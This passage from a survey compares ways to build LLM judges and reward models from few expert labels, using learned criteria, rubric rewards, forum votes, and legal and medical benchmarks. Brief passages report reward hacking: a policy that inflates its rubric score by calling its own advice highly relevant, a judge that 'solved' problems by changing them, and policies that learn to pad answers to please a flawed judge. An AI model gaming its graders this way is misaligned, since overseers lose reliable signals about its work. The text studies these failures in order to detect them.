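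But suppose the judge wrongly treats the deadline in Tennessee as two years. The good criterion then also leads it to pick B, so the method rejects that criterion. After a few more attempts, the model may propose "Prefer the shorter deadline, to be on the safe side." This criterion passes because it makes the judge pick A, but for a client in California, who has two years, it would favour an answer that gives one year. The check ensures only that a criterion reproduces the lawyer's choice on a single pair, and can't show that it was the lawyer's reason.

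### Keeping a small, varied set

After a few dozen pairs, the pool contains many criteria that mean almost the same thing. To choose among them, Xie and colleagues convert each criterion into an embedding and look for the set with the highest coding rate:

C = ½ · log det( I + EᵀE / (ε² · m) )

Here m is the number of criteria in the set, and the columns of E are their embeddings. The entries of EᵀE measure how similar each criterion is to each of the others, and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant is large when the embeddings point in different directions. For embeddings of length 1, the formula gives these values:

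| Criteria in the set | C |
|---|---|
| One | 0.80 |
| Two identical ones | 0.80 |
| Two with a similarity of 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Two unrelated ones | 1.10 |
| Two unrelated ones and a copy of one of them | 1.07 |

Duplicating a lone criterion leaves the score C unchanged, and adding a duplicate to an already varied set lowers it. The method adds whichever criterion raises C most and stops when the gain becomes too small. In the main experiment, it processed ten pairs at a time and stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a model then sorted under five headings.

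The coding rate measures how varied the criteria are, not how important they are. A criterion about British spelling would score well because it is unlike the others, while one about checking kidney function might be left out because it resembles one about drug interactions. Stopping early can also miss rare concerns. A consideration that matters in 1% of cases has a 49% chance of not coming up in any of 70 pairs.

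### How much did the 70 labels add?

The criteria came from 70 pairs of everyday conversations that people had compared. The table shows how the criteria affected Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and its average score over four benchmarks. Skywork is a family of supervised reward models.

| Judge or reward model | Labels | RewardBench 2 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
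| Qwen3-8B without help | 0 | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with examples in the prompt | 5 | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with hand-written instructions | 0 | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with learned criteria | 70 | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 40 million | 86.5% | 90.9% |

On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B with 70 labels did better than a version of Skywork trained on 26 million, although the Llama version of Skywork beat both by a wide margin. The number of labels was not the only difference, since Qwen3-8B reasoned about each question ten times and took a majority vote, while Skywork gives each answer a single score.

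Several of Xie and colleagues' other results suggest that the judge had already learned most of what the criteria contained. Hand-written instructions, which used no labels, produced 4.6 of the 6.5 points gained on RewardBench 2, though they helped much less on average across the four benchmarks. Criteria learned from GPT-4's labels worked almost as well as those learned from people's labels (84.4% and 84.6% on average). When the researchers repeated the process five times with different pairs, scores on RewardBench 2 typically varied by only about 0.4 points. If the annotators' particular choices had mattered much, changing the annotators or the pairs should have made more difference.

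The criteria are also so general that an experienced editor could have written them without seeing any labels. The five headings cover factual accuracy, compliance with the user's request, clarity, completeness and consistency with the context.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so 70 labels carry at most 70 bits, about as much as nine letters of plain text. The questions and answers contain more information, but the rest of what is needed to judge has to come from the model that writes the criteria and the judge that applies them.

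The same criteria helped a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, only slightly. Its accuracy rose from 43.8% to 45.4% on RewardBench 2, where most questions have four answers and guessing would get about 25%. With the stronger Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose by 10.3 points on safety and 8.8 on factual questions, but only 0.6 on mathematics. Telling a judge to check the calculation doesn't help much if it already attempts this or can't do the calculation.

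Whether 70 labels are enough for doctors therefore depends on how their preferences differ from the judge's. Some differences are easy to put into words. For example, a hospital might want every reply about blood thinners to include the phone number of its anticoagulation clinic. No model could predict that, but a single labeled pair might reveal it, and one sentence can state it. Other preferences are harder to write down, such as how strongly to warn a patient with mild chest pain. Criteria also can't easily make up for medical facts the judge lacks.

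To find out which problem it has, a team can take pairs on which the judge disagreed with the doctors, have a doctor write the ideal criterion for each, and run the judge again with those criteria. If the judge now picks the right answer, it only needed better instructions. If it still picks the wrong one, the team should give it the relevant guideline or train it.

### When experts write the criteria themselves

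Experts can skip the labels and write down what they want. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, each question usually has its own list of criteria with weights. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

A doctor might write this list for the warfarin question:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
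| Advises against ibuprofen | +9 |
| Explains the risk of bleeding | +5 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | +3 |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −8 |

The doctor's preferred answer meets the first three and gets 17/17, or 1. The answer that recommends ibuprofen gets −8/17, or about −0.47. One that says only "Don't take ibuprofen" gets 0.53. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these numbers have a fixed meaning, so a team could send patients only answers that score above 0.9.

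A reply can also meet the first three criteria and then add that aspirin is fine. That reply gets a perfect score, even though aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, because the doctor didn't think to forbid recommending it.

This kind of reward makes reinforcement learning possible for tasks whose answers a computer can't check. Rubrics can also help with checkable answers by grading the reasoning behind them, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

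A model can draft the list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model the question and a reference answer and has it write four kinds of criteria: essential, important, optional and common pitfalls. Essential criteria include critical facts and safety checks, and an answer without them fails. An expert would then need to supply only the reference answer, though the model may miss whatever that answer leaves out.

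*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compared criteria written by experts with those written by a model. Experts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics wrote an average of 18 criteria for each question. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,864 of these questions with different rewards and tested it on 332 others.

| Reward used in training | Score on experts' criteria | Accuracy on GPQA |
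|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.6% | 34.7% |
| Overall grade from a model, no criteria | 36.7% | 34.5% |
| Criteria written by a model | 37.1% | 36.6% |
| Criteria written by experts | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| Experts' criteria plus new ones added during training | 41.5% | 38.1% |

Experts' criteria did better than a model's on the first test, but that test also used criteria that experts wrote to the same guidelines. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the two did almost equally well.

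The last row shows Rezaei and colleagues' own method, OnlineRubrics, which looks for gaps like the one about aspirin. During training, a second model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. It lists differences that the criteria don't cover and turns them into new criteria. This can catch tricks the policy learns, such as trying to raise its score by describing its own advice as highly relevant.

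Rezaei and colleagues give a formal reason for adding missing criteria. They prove that the error in the direction of training is at most a constant times the total weight of the criteria that are missing. If the only missing criterion is a warning about aspirin that deserves a weight of 8, adding it reduces that total from 8 to zero. The proof assumes that the new criteria are correct, but they come from a model, so an expert should check them too.

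### Cost and auditability

Writing criteria for each question takes a lot of expert time. If an expert paid $150 an hour takes half an hour to write a list of 18 criteria, each list costs $75, as much as three comparisons, and lists for 1,864 questions cost about $140,000. Shorter lists may be enough. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined an existing dataset in which most lists had at least seven criteria. Deleting one or two criteria from each list and retraining the reward model changed its accuracy by no more than 0.4 points.

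Combining learned criteria with expert review is much cheaper. Seventy labels cost $1,750, and a doctor could probably review the resulting 60 criteria in two hours for another $300. The doctor can delete the criterion about British spelling and correct "Prefer the shorter deadline" before it does any harm, whereas nobody can read the weights of a supervised reward model in this way.

Readable criteria still depend on the judge's interpretation. A doctor and a language model may both accept the criterion "conveys appropriate urgency" but disagree about what is appropriate. Rezaei and colleagues also found that models were worse at checking experts' criteria than everyday ones, averaging 0.77 and 0.81 respectively on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

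### Learning one expert's preferences from other people's

Suppose a hospital has a reward model trained on the choices of many psychiatrists, and a new psychiatrist joins who cares more than most about whether patients seek help. The hospital wants to adapt the model to this psychiatrist after only a few choices. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) train a reward model that adapts to a person in this way in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*. The model converts each of the person's past choices into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and uses the average as an extra input when it scores an answer.

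In each training step, the model is given up to ten choices by one person and predicts other choices by the same person. It therefore learns how people's preferences tend to differ and which choices reveal those differences. It can then adapt to someone new without further training.

In a simulation with two types of people who agreed on many pairs but not all, accuracy rose quickly with the number of choices the model saw:

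| Choices seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% |
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 88.2% |
| 5 | 93.6% |
| 10 | 97.2% |

Some choices are much more informative than others. Suppose half of all people always pick the more helpful answer and half always pick the more honest one. Kobalczyk and colleagues show that after a single choice, the best possible guess about a person's type is wrong with probability

¼ + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

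where ρ is the correlation between helpfulness and honesty across the answers. If more helpful answers are always less honest (ρ = −1), one choice settles the matter. If the two are unrelated, the error is 25%. At ρ = 0.7 it is 37%, and at ρ = 1 it is 50%, because both types of people choose the same answers. The hospital should therefore ask the new psychiatrist about pairs on which earlier psychiatrists disagreed. Pairs with an obvious winner would reveal almost nothing about this person.

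This method is difficult to use because it first needs labels from many experts. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used simulated people instead in *FSPO*. For general questions, they had language models invent 1,500 personas and choose between answers as each persona would. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write answers that suit a person after seeing a few of that person's choices. With simulated people it hadn't seen, its answers beat the original model's 82.6% of the time. Giving the original model the same choices in its prompt produced a win rate of 63.2%.

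The training also carried over to real people. Fifty volunteers from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, made a few choices and then compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised answer to the original model's 68% of the time.

Singh and colleagues deliberately kept to harmless matters of taste, such as travel. Simulating psychiatrists would be riskier. If the language model simulates the differences between psychiatrists incorrectly, the model trained on those simulations will interpret a real psychiatrist's choices in terms of the wrong differences. A few choices also can't describe anyone in much detail, since eight choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of person.

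### Pretraining on forum votes

Votes on internet forums are another source of other people's preferences. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, then fine-tuned them on smaller sets of ordinary preference labels. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model on four of the tests.

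| Test | 7,000 labels, no forum votes | 7,000 labels after forum votes | 100,000 labels, no forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in mathematics | 69.9% | 77.2% | 72.8% |
| Correct code | 60.8% | 69.3% | 67.3% |
| Polished answers with serious flaws | 83.1% | 89.8% | 87.3% |
| Ordinary users' preferences | 64.8% | 66.7% | 65.1% |

Models trained on forum votes and then on 7,000 labels did better than models trained on 100,000 labels alone in 16 of 18 tests. The forum votes may not explain the whole difference, because the labels also differed in quality. Trained annotators made the smaller set, while GPT-4 scored the larger one. But the votes helped more when there were fewer labels. In mathematics, they added 7.2 points with 7,000 labels, 5.4 with 100,000 and 3.7 with 800,000.

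Forum votes seem to teach a model to recognise errors more than to match particular people's tastes. As the number of votes grew, the models kept getting better at spotting flawed answers but not at predicting subjective preferences. They were also slow to stop favouring longer answers. Early in training, they were right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won but only 57% of pairs in which the shorter one had won. Accuracy on the second kind of pair then rose slowly over millions of pairs. A few hundred expert labels are unlikely to remove this bias on their own, so it helps to start with a model that has already lost most of it.

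Getting 7,000 labels from doctors would still cost $175,000, and Wang, Lin and colleagues did not test a smaller set. Forum voters also need no qualifications, so a confident but outdated answer about a drug or a deadline can get many votes.

### Tests with doctors, lawyers and other professionals

Professionals have mostly contributed to this work by writing criteria. Scientists and mathematicians wrote them for Rezaei and colleagues, and physicians wrote them for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) also uses rubrics guided by subject-matter experts to train AI agents.

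None of the four papers that adapt a judge with a handful of labels reports using doctors' or lawyers' choices. Activation Reward Models and Auto-Rubric used general benchmarks and everyday conversations, Kobalczyk and colleagues simulated their users, and Singh and colleagues recruited members of the public.

A trial with doctors would need far more labels to test the judge than to steer it. If a judge agrees with doctors about 80% of the time, measuring that rate to within three points takes roughly 680 labelled pairs, or $17,000. With only 100 test pairs, the margin is about eight points, larger than the 6.5-point gain that 70 labels produced on RewardBench 2. Running the judge on the same pairs with and without the criteria would narrow the margin, because only the pairs where its choice changes would affect the comparison.

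## Do external judges or trained reward models agree better with doctors and lawyers?

A law firm that wants to grade a language model's answers may not need to train a model. It can ask a strong general-purpose model to compare the answers, or download an existing reward model. In law, the strongest external judges currently match human graders more often than trained reward models do, although the graders in the best comparison were law students. In medicine, direct comparisons are rare. The closest to one is GFRIEND's 83% against GPT-4o's 81%. Most medical studies only measure how well external judges match clinicians.

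### 1,331 pairs from Chinese law

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. The pairs cover five levels of skill: knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding (extracting a timeline from a case file), analysis (identifying the disputed issues), decision (predicting a prison sentence) and writing (drafting an indictment). The table shows how often some of the models picked the better answer.

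| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | External judge | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | External judge | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | External judge, open weights | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Generative reward model | 78.3% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | Supervised reward model | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | External judge, open weights | 75.7% |
| LegalOne-8B | Legal specialist, used as a judge | 74.7% |
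| GPT-4o | External judge | 74.6% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised reward model | 70.9% |

Claude leads the best trained reward model by almost nine points, too much to be explained by sampling error of about two points either way for each figure. But the trained reward models all have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with that of size. The two best reward models beat Qwen3-8B, a judge of their own size, by about 2.5 points. A hospital or firm that can only run small models might therefore do better with a trained reward model than with an external judge.

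Specialising in law didn't help much. LegalOne-8B beat Qwen3-8B on knowledge (83.5% to 76.5%), but it scored 54.8% on writing, which is close to guessing. This suggests that knowing the statutes and grading a draft indictment are different skills.

General benchmarks are also a poor guide to which reward model to download. The Llama version of Skywork scores higher than the Qwen version on RewardBench 2, but seven points lower here. Qwen has seen more Chinese text, which may explain part of the reversal.

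### A filter that may favour external judges

Huang and colleagues built the pairs in a way that could exaggerate the lead of external judges. Annotators with legal training wrote grading criteria for each question from a reference answer. Google's proprietary model Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored most of the answers against these criteria, and simple rules scored the rest. For example, a predicted prison sentence lost one point for every month it differed from the true one. Five master's students in law then checked pairs whose scores clearly differed, and the researchers kept only those on which the student agreed with the automatic score.

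Suppose Gemini and the students agree on 80 of 100 candidate pairs. An external judge that shares some of Gemini's mistakes agrees with the students on 72 of those 80 pairs and 8 of the other 20. A trained reward model with unrelated errors agrees with the students on 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20. Both agree with the students on 80 of the 100 pairs, but once the filter removes the 20 disputed pairs, the external judge scores 90% and the reward model 80%.

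The actual bias may be much smaller than this. The judges did not tend to favour their own answers, and Gemini 3 Flash finished behind Claude and GPT-5.5, so the filter didn't obviously help Google's models. To measure the effect properly, the researchers would have to put the disputed pairs back and score every judge against the students' choices.

The students agreed with each other on 79% of the double-checked pairs, or 84% without ties, but only about 5% of all pairs were double-checked. Agreement was 96% on writing tasks and 65% on analysis tasks, which is odd because the long legal documents in the writing tasks should be harder to compare. One possible reason is that on writing tasks the students could read Gemini's explanation of its scores, and people who read the same explanation are more likely to agree, even if it is wrong.

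The filter removed many of the pairs on which a student and Gemini disagreed, and those were probably the harder ones. These figures therefore don't show that Claude, at 87%, agrees with law students more than they agree with each other.

### A reference answer or 39,000 training pairs?

Giving the judge a reference answer raised Claude's accuracy from 86.9% to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7%. The effect was largest on decisions, where Claude's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 96.1%. Almost half of those pairs involve predicting a prison sentence, so a judge given the true sentence only has to check which prediction is closer. The reference helped Claude less on writing, and GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 did worse with it than without it, perhaps because a good indictment can take many forms.

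These gains overstate what a law firm could expect, because the annotators had used the same reference answers to write the grading criteria. A firm also rarely has a reference answer to a client's new question, and an expert could usually compare two answers faster than they could write one. However, one reference answer can help grade every answer to its question, while a comparison label covers only one pair. If a policy writes thousands of answers to the same few hundred questions during training, writing reference answers could be a better use of expert time than labeling comparisons.

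Asking the judges to write their own criteria before comparing the answers did not reliably improve their accuracy. Claude's accuracy fell by about one point and Kimi K2.5's by nine, while GPT-4o's rose by one. The criteria tended to be generic, such as clarity and completeness, and missed the specific legal issue.

Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on about 39,000 legal pairs, 33,000 from exam questions and 6,000 from an existing legal dataset. For each question, GPT-5.2 scored six answers using a reference answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair.

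| Version | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| No training, with a reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Supervised reward model, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Supervised reward model, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative reward model, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Generative reward model, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |

Supervised training improved the older Qwen2.5-7B by about seven points, and the extra 33,000 pairs then added nothing. The same training made Qwen3-8B worse. The best result after training was 79.0%, slightly below the 79.3% that Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model from the same family, scored without this training. A firm with its own computers could therefore have got the same improvement by running a bigger model.

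At $25 a label, 39,000 expert comparisons would cost almost $1 million, but the experiment doesn't show what buying them would achieve, because every label came from GPT-5.2. The training pairs may also have been too easy. They contrast the best and worst of six answers, while the two answers in a test pair can be much closer in quality.

A final experiment tested whether judges that rank higher on LegalRewardBench also select better answers in practice. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal benchmarks, and each of ten judges selected the best one. The average score was 51.0 without selection, 52.4 with the Qwen version of Skywork and 54.3 with Claude Opus 4.5. The ten judges ranked in nearly the same order as on LegalRewardBench, so better judges did find better answers, although the gain from choosing among four answers by a small model was modest.

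### When length hides the lesson

The result might have been better with different training pairs. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built another benchmark also called LegalRewardBench. It tests whether a reward model prefers answers that the supplied legal passages support, and whether it prefers a refusal when the passages don't contain the answer.

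The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with ten passages, which didn't always include the relevant one. Four models wrote answers, another model labelled them, and comparing the labels produced 1,220 pairs. The researchers then trained Ministral-8B, a small open model, with DPO and tested how often it scored the better answer higher.

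| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs about supported answers | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs with balanced lengths | 81.8% |
| Legal pairs with balanced lengths, plus general pairs | 84.9% |

The legal pairs added less than three points until Franzone and colleagues balanced their lengths. A correct refusal may take one sentence, while the unsupported answer it should outrank takes several paragraphs. In other pairs, the better answer is longer because it includes an important exception. Such pairs can teach a model contradictory lessons about length and little about the law. To prevent this, the researchers had refusals and bad answers rewritten to match the length and structure of good ones, while keeping the original faults.

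This result is encouraging for anyone with little expert time, since all the legal pairs come from 100 questions. But GPT-OSS-120B produced the labels, so the 84.9% measures agreement with that model, not with lawyers. Labels from other models reversed only 1.2% of the pairs, so random mistakes are unlikely, but the models could still share the same mistakes.

The trained model also improved on US law. Before training, it preferred "Yes" for practically every yes-or-no question about housing statutes. Training raised its accuracy on these questions from 54.2% to 70.4%. Its accuracy on US bar exam questions rose by 4.3 points, which is within sampling error. The larger Qwen3.5-27B gained only about two points on housing and one on the bar exam. The ability to check an answer against a supplied statute seems to carry over between countries more easily than knowledge of the law does.

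*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used legal experts to define a good answer instead of having them label preference pairs. The definition has three parts: a style close to that of real court documents, the right elements (parties, facts, statutes and decision), and sound reasoning. Rules and an external judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored answers on each part. The researchers then turned the scores into pairs and trained a reward model based on Qwen3-8B for each part.

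In the style test, each method had to tell genuine court text from a model's imitation. For the other two parts, each method chose one of five models' answers to each question, and the table shows how well the chosen answers scored.

| Method | Style | Elements | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice or average answer | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Original rules and external judge | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
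| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |
| Trained legal reward models | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |

The trained models did better than the rules and judge that had supplied their labels. That is possible because the original scores were coarse and often tied, while a trained model gives finer scores. DeepSeek also had to score each answer separately, and might have done better comparing two answers side by side, as the judges did in Huang and colleagues' study.

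For elements, a model trained on 2,244 pairs nearly matched Skywork, which was trained on 26 million. However, the tests measure agreement with court documents, known answers and another model's grading. A client who wants to know whether to settle might prefer an answer that is unlike a court judgment, so the style score in particular could lead a reward model to favor the wrong answers.

### GPT-4o marks an exam

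The sharpest disagreement between an LLM judge and legal experts comes from a Polish exam for candidates to the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates have to write a judgment as part of the exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam. The official committee and GPT-4o each marked the models' judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o's prompt included the official criteria and a correct legal analysis.

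| Author of the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish open model | 8 | 85 |

The committee and GPT-4o agreed fairly well on language but differed mainly on the law. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave each of the three texts 0 points out of 30, while GPT-4o gave each 28. Among other faults, the models that wrote the texts had cited provisions that don't exist and applied real ones to the wrong issues. The committee itself found that the best text looked legitimate until read carefully.

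GPT-4o would have passed three texts that should have failed, so it can't be used to decide whether a single answer is good enough. It would have scored better in a pairwise test, getting two of the three pairs right. It ranked both stronger texts above Bielik's but put GPT-4.1 and Claude in the wrong order.

Three texts are a very small sample, and the committee knew that AI had written them. GPT-4o is also an older model, and it scored 12 points below Claude Opus 4.7 on Huang and colleagues' benchmark. Still, the committee's strictness doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o gave 28 out of 30 to a text containing invented law when it had been given a correct analysis.

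### What the medical reviews found

Two reviews collect the evidence on external judges in healthcare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 134 studies, and *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49. Most of the judges were prompted general-purpose models, usually from OpenAI. Only 10 of the 134 studies used a fine-tuned judge, which helps explain why the two approaches are so hard to compare in medicine.

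Li, Li and colleagues found 13 studies that reported how often the judge agreed with experts. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Ten studies also reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and the median was 0.78. These figures combine tasks as different as checking the quality of medical images and grading therapy sessions. Researchers may also be more willing to publish high agreement rates, so typical agreement may be lower.

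Measured agreement can depend heavily on whether the judge is compared with any one expert or with the majority. In one of the studies, the judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. If experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer will match at least one of them, so the first measure counts the judge as agreeing whatever it answers.

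The other review found that many teams do little checking. Of its 49 studies, 13 involved no human experts, and the median among the rest was three experts. Across all the studies, 36 of the 49 did not test for bias. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, which is closer to comparing two pieces of medical advice.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues also cite the largest comparison with physicians, from OpenAI's HealthBench, which involved 262 of them. Here the grader reads an answer and decides whether it meets a criterion that a physician wrote, such as telling the patient when to seek emergency care. The measure of agreement is macro-F1. It starts with an F1 score for each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met":

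F1 = 2 × correct uses of the verdict / (times the grader gave it + times the physician gave it)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Suppose a physician finds that 80 of 100 criteria are met, and a grader marks all 100 as met. The grader agrees with the physician 80% of the time. Its F1 is 160/180, or 0.89, for "met" but zero for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. Macro-F1 therefore penalizes a grader that never finds a fault, even when its plain agreement is high.

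The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between the grader and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians. MedHELM, a medical benchmark that recruited 49 clinicians, had a similar result. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a panel of models and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians.

By this standard, the grader is about as good as another physician. But the standard is low, because physicians disagree so often that even an excellent grader couldn't score very high. The task also leaves out much of what makes medical judgement difficult, because a physician has already decided what a good answer must contain and the grader only has to check for it.

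### The same verdict for different reasons

Judges do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what an answer has left out. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra medical training. The judges scored answers to patients' questions for completeness, using a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on possible harm, or a checklist for each question.

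One dataset, MedExpert, has 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians marked what was missing from each answer and how dangerous the omission was. The other dataset has 1,281 answers from HealthBench, with criteria written by physicians.

The researchers measured the results with AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5. On MedExpert, the scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, so the judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. On HealthBench, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. OpenBioLLM did no better than the other judges, much like the legal specialist in the Chinese tests.

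Showing the judges examples marked by clinicians made them flag more answers as incomplete, but didn't consistently help them flag the right ones. On the three-point scale with HealthBench answers, Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

For HealthBench, DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 decide which answers met the physicians' criteria, so the verdicts they treat as the clinicians' are partly GPT-4.1's. When the judges received the same criteria, their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. The researchers rightly exclude this result as circular, though it fits the earlier pattern that models are much better at applying an expert's criteria than at coming up with them. MedExpert doesn't rely on GPT-4.1's verdicts, since clinicians marked the omissions directly, and the judges did worst there.

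Judges often reached the same verdict as the clinician for different reasons. When a judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission 25% of the time, partly overlapping ones 45% of the time and entirely different ones 30% of the time. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician said the answer lacked a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

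A policy trained on that judge's scores would learn to add a paragraph about pre-eclampsia and still wouldn't mention falling weights. Its scores would rise, and a test that compared only verdicts might not reveal the problem. Checking reasons needs few labels. If doctors explain 50 of their choices in a sentence each, the team can compare those explanations with the judge's.

The 25% calls for caution, partly because GPT-5 Mini decided whether the reasons matched. Two clinicians might also name different omissions in the same answer, so the figure would be more informative alongside the match rate for pairs of clinicians. In addition, none of the three judges was among the strongest models of 2026. The spread of results in law suggests that a better model would do better, but not necessarily well enough to replace clinicians.

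### Length, position and local knowledge

Many judges favour longer answers, as clinicians do to some extent. In Huang and colleagues' legal pairs, the better answer was a third longer on average, and almost twice as long at the decision level. A judge that favours longer answers would therefore score higher on these pairs even with no legal knowledge. A team can check its own labelled pairs for this problem by calculating how often the experts chose the longer answer. If always picking the longer answer gets 70%, a judge that gets 75% has added little. It also helps to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the experts chose the shorter answer.

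Position bias means that the judge's choice depends on which answer comes first in the prompt. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders, as Huang and colleagues did. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 10, and changes its choice on 30. Its average accuracy is 75%, but it is right on 86% of the 70 pairs where it is consistent. The other 30 are good candidates for an expert to review, and they can be found without any labels.

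Only 3 of the 49 studies in the smaller review tested for position bias, and one tested for length bias. Li, Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores should vary by less than 5% when the order of the answers changes, and that the correlation between score and length should be below 0.2 among answers of similar quality. They present these limits as starting points, since nobody has yet calibrated them on clinical tasks.

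Missing local knowledge is harder to detect from the judge's behaviour. An external judge has no information about which drugs a hospital stocks, whether its anticoagulation clinic closes on Fridays, or whether a particular court requires paper filings, unless someone puts it in the prompt. It may also lack the patient's history. None of the 49 studies examined whether judges accounted for the patient's circumstances. Retrieval, in which software looks up relevant guidelines or records and adds them to the prompt, could supply much of this information, but only 6 of the 134 studies in the larger review used retrieval for the judge.

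A trained reward model doesn't automatically have this knowledge either. It can learn that doctors prefer answers with the clinic's phone number, but if the number changes, the training labels will be wrong. With an external judge, someone only has to edit the prompt.

Judges can also misread the task. Li, Li and colleagues describe one based on GPT-4o that "solved" matching problems by changing them. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people about medical concepts in their original form (a kappa of 0.78) but poorly after the researchers altered them (0.24). A high score on typical cases may therefore be weak evidence of how a judge handles unusual ones, so the test set should include answers with deliberately planted errors. The team should report results on these answers separately, because they aren't a random sample of what patients will see.

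### Spending labels on checking a judge

A team with a few hundred labels can use them to check an external judge or to train a reward model, and checking takes fewer labels. The table shows the plausible range for the true agreement rate, given the rate in a random sample.

| Agreement in the sample | With 100 labels ($2,500) | With 500 labels ($12,500) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% to 69% | 56% to 64% |
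| 70% | 60% to 78% | 66% to 74% |
| 80% | 71% to 87% | 76% to 83% |
| 90% | 83% to 94% | 87% to 92% |

One hundred labels are enough to reject a judge that is barely better than guessing or to recognise a very good one. They are too few to distinguish a judge with a true agreement rate of 75% from one at 80%, because the margin of error is about eight points. With 500 labels, the margin falls to about three and a half points, but if those labels are split equally across five specialties, it is still about eight points within each specialty.

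Checking for rare, dangerous mistakes takes more labels. If a judge never picks a dangerous answer in 100 random pairs, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 3%. After 500 pairs without one, the upper limit on that rate is about 0.6%.

Choosing between two judges can be much cheaper than measuring the accuracy of either one, because only the pairs on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose a hospital runs two judges on 500 random pairs and they differ on 100. Its doctors only need to label those 100, which costs $2,500 instead of $12,500. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about four points, the same as if they had labelled all 500. These labels don't show how accurate the better judge is or which mistakes both judges make, so the hospital should also have doctors label a small random sample of the other 400.

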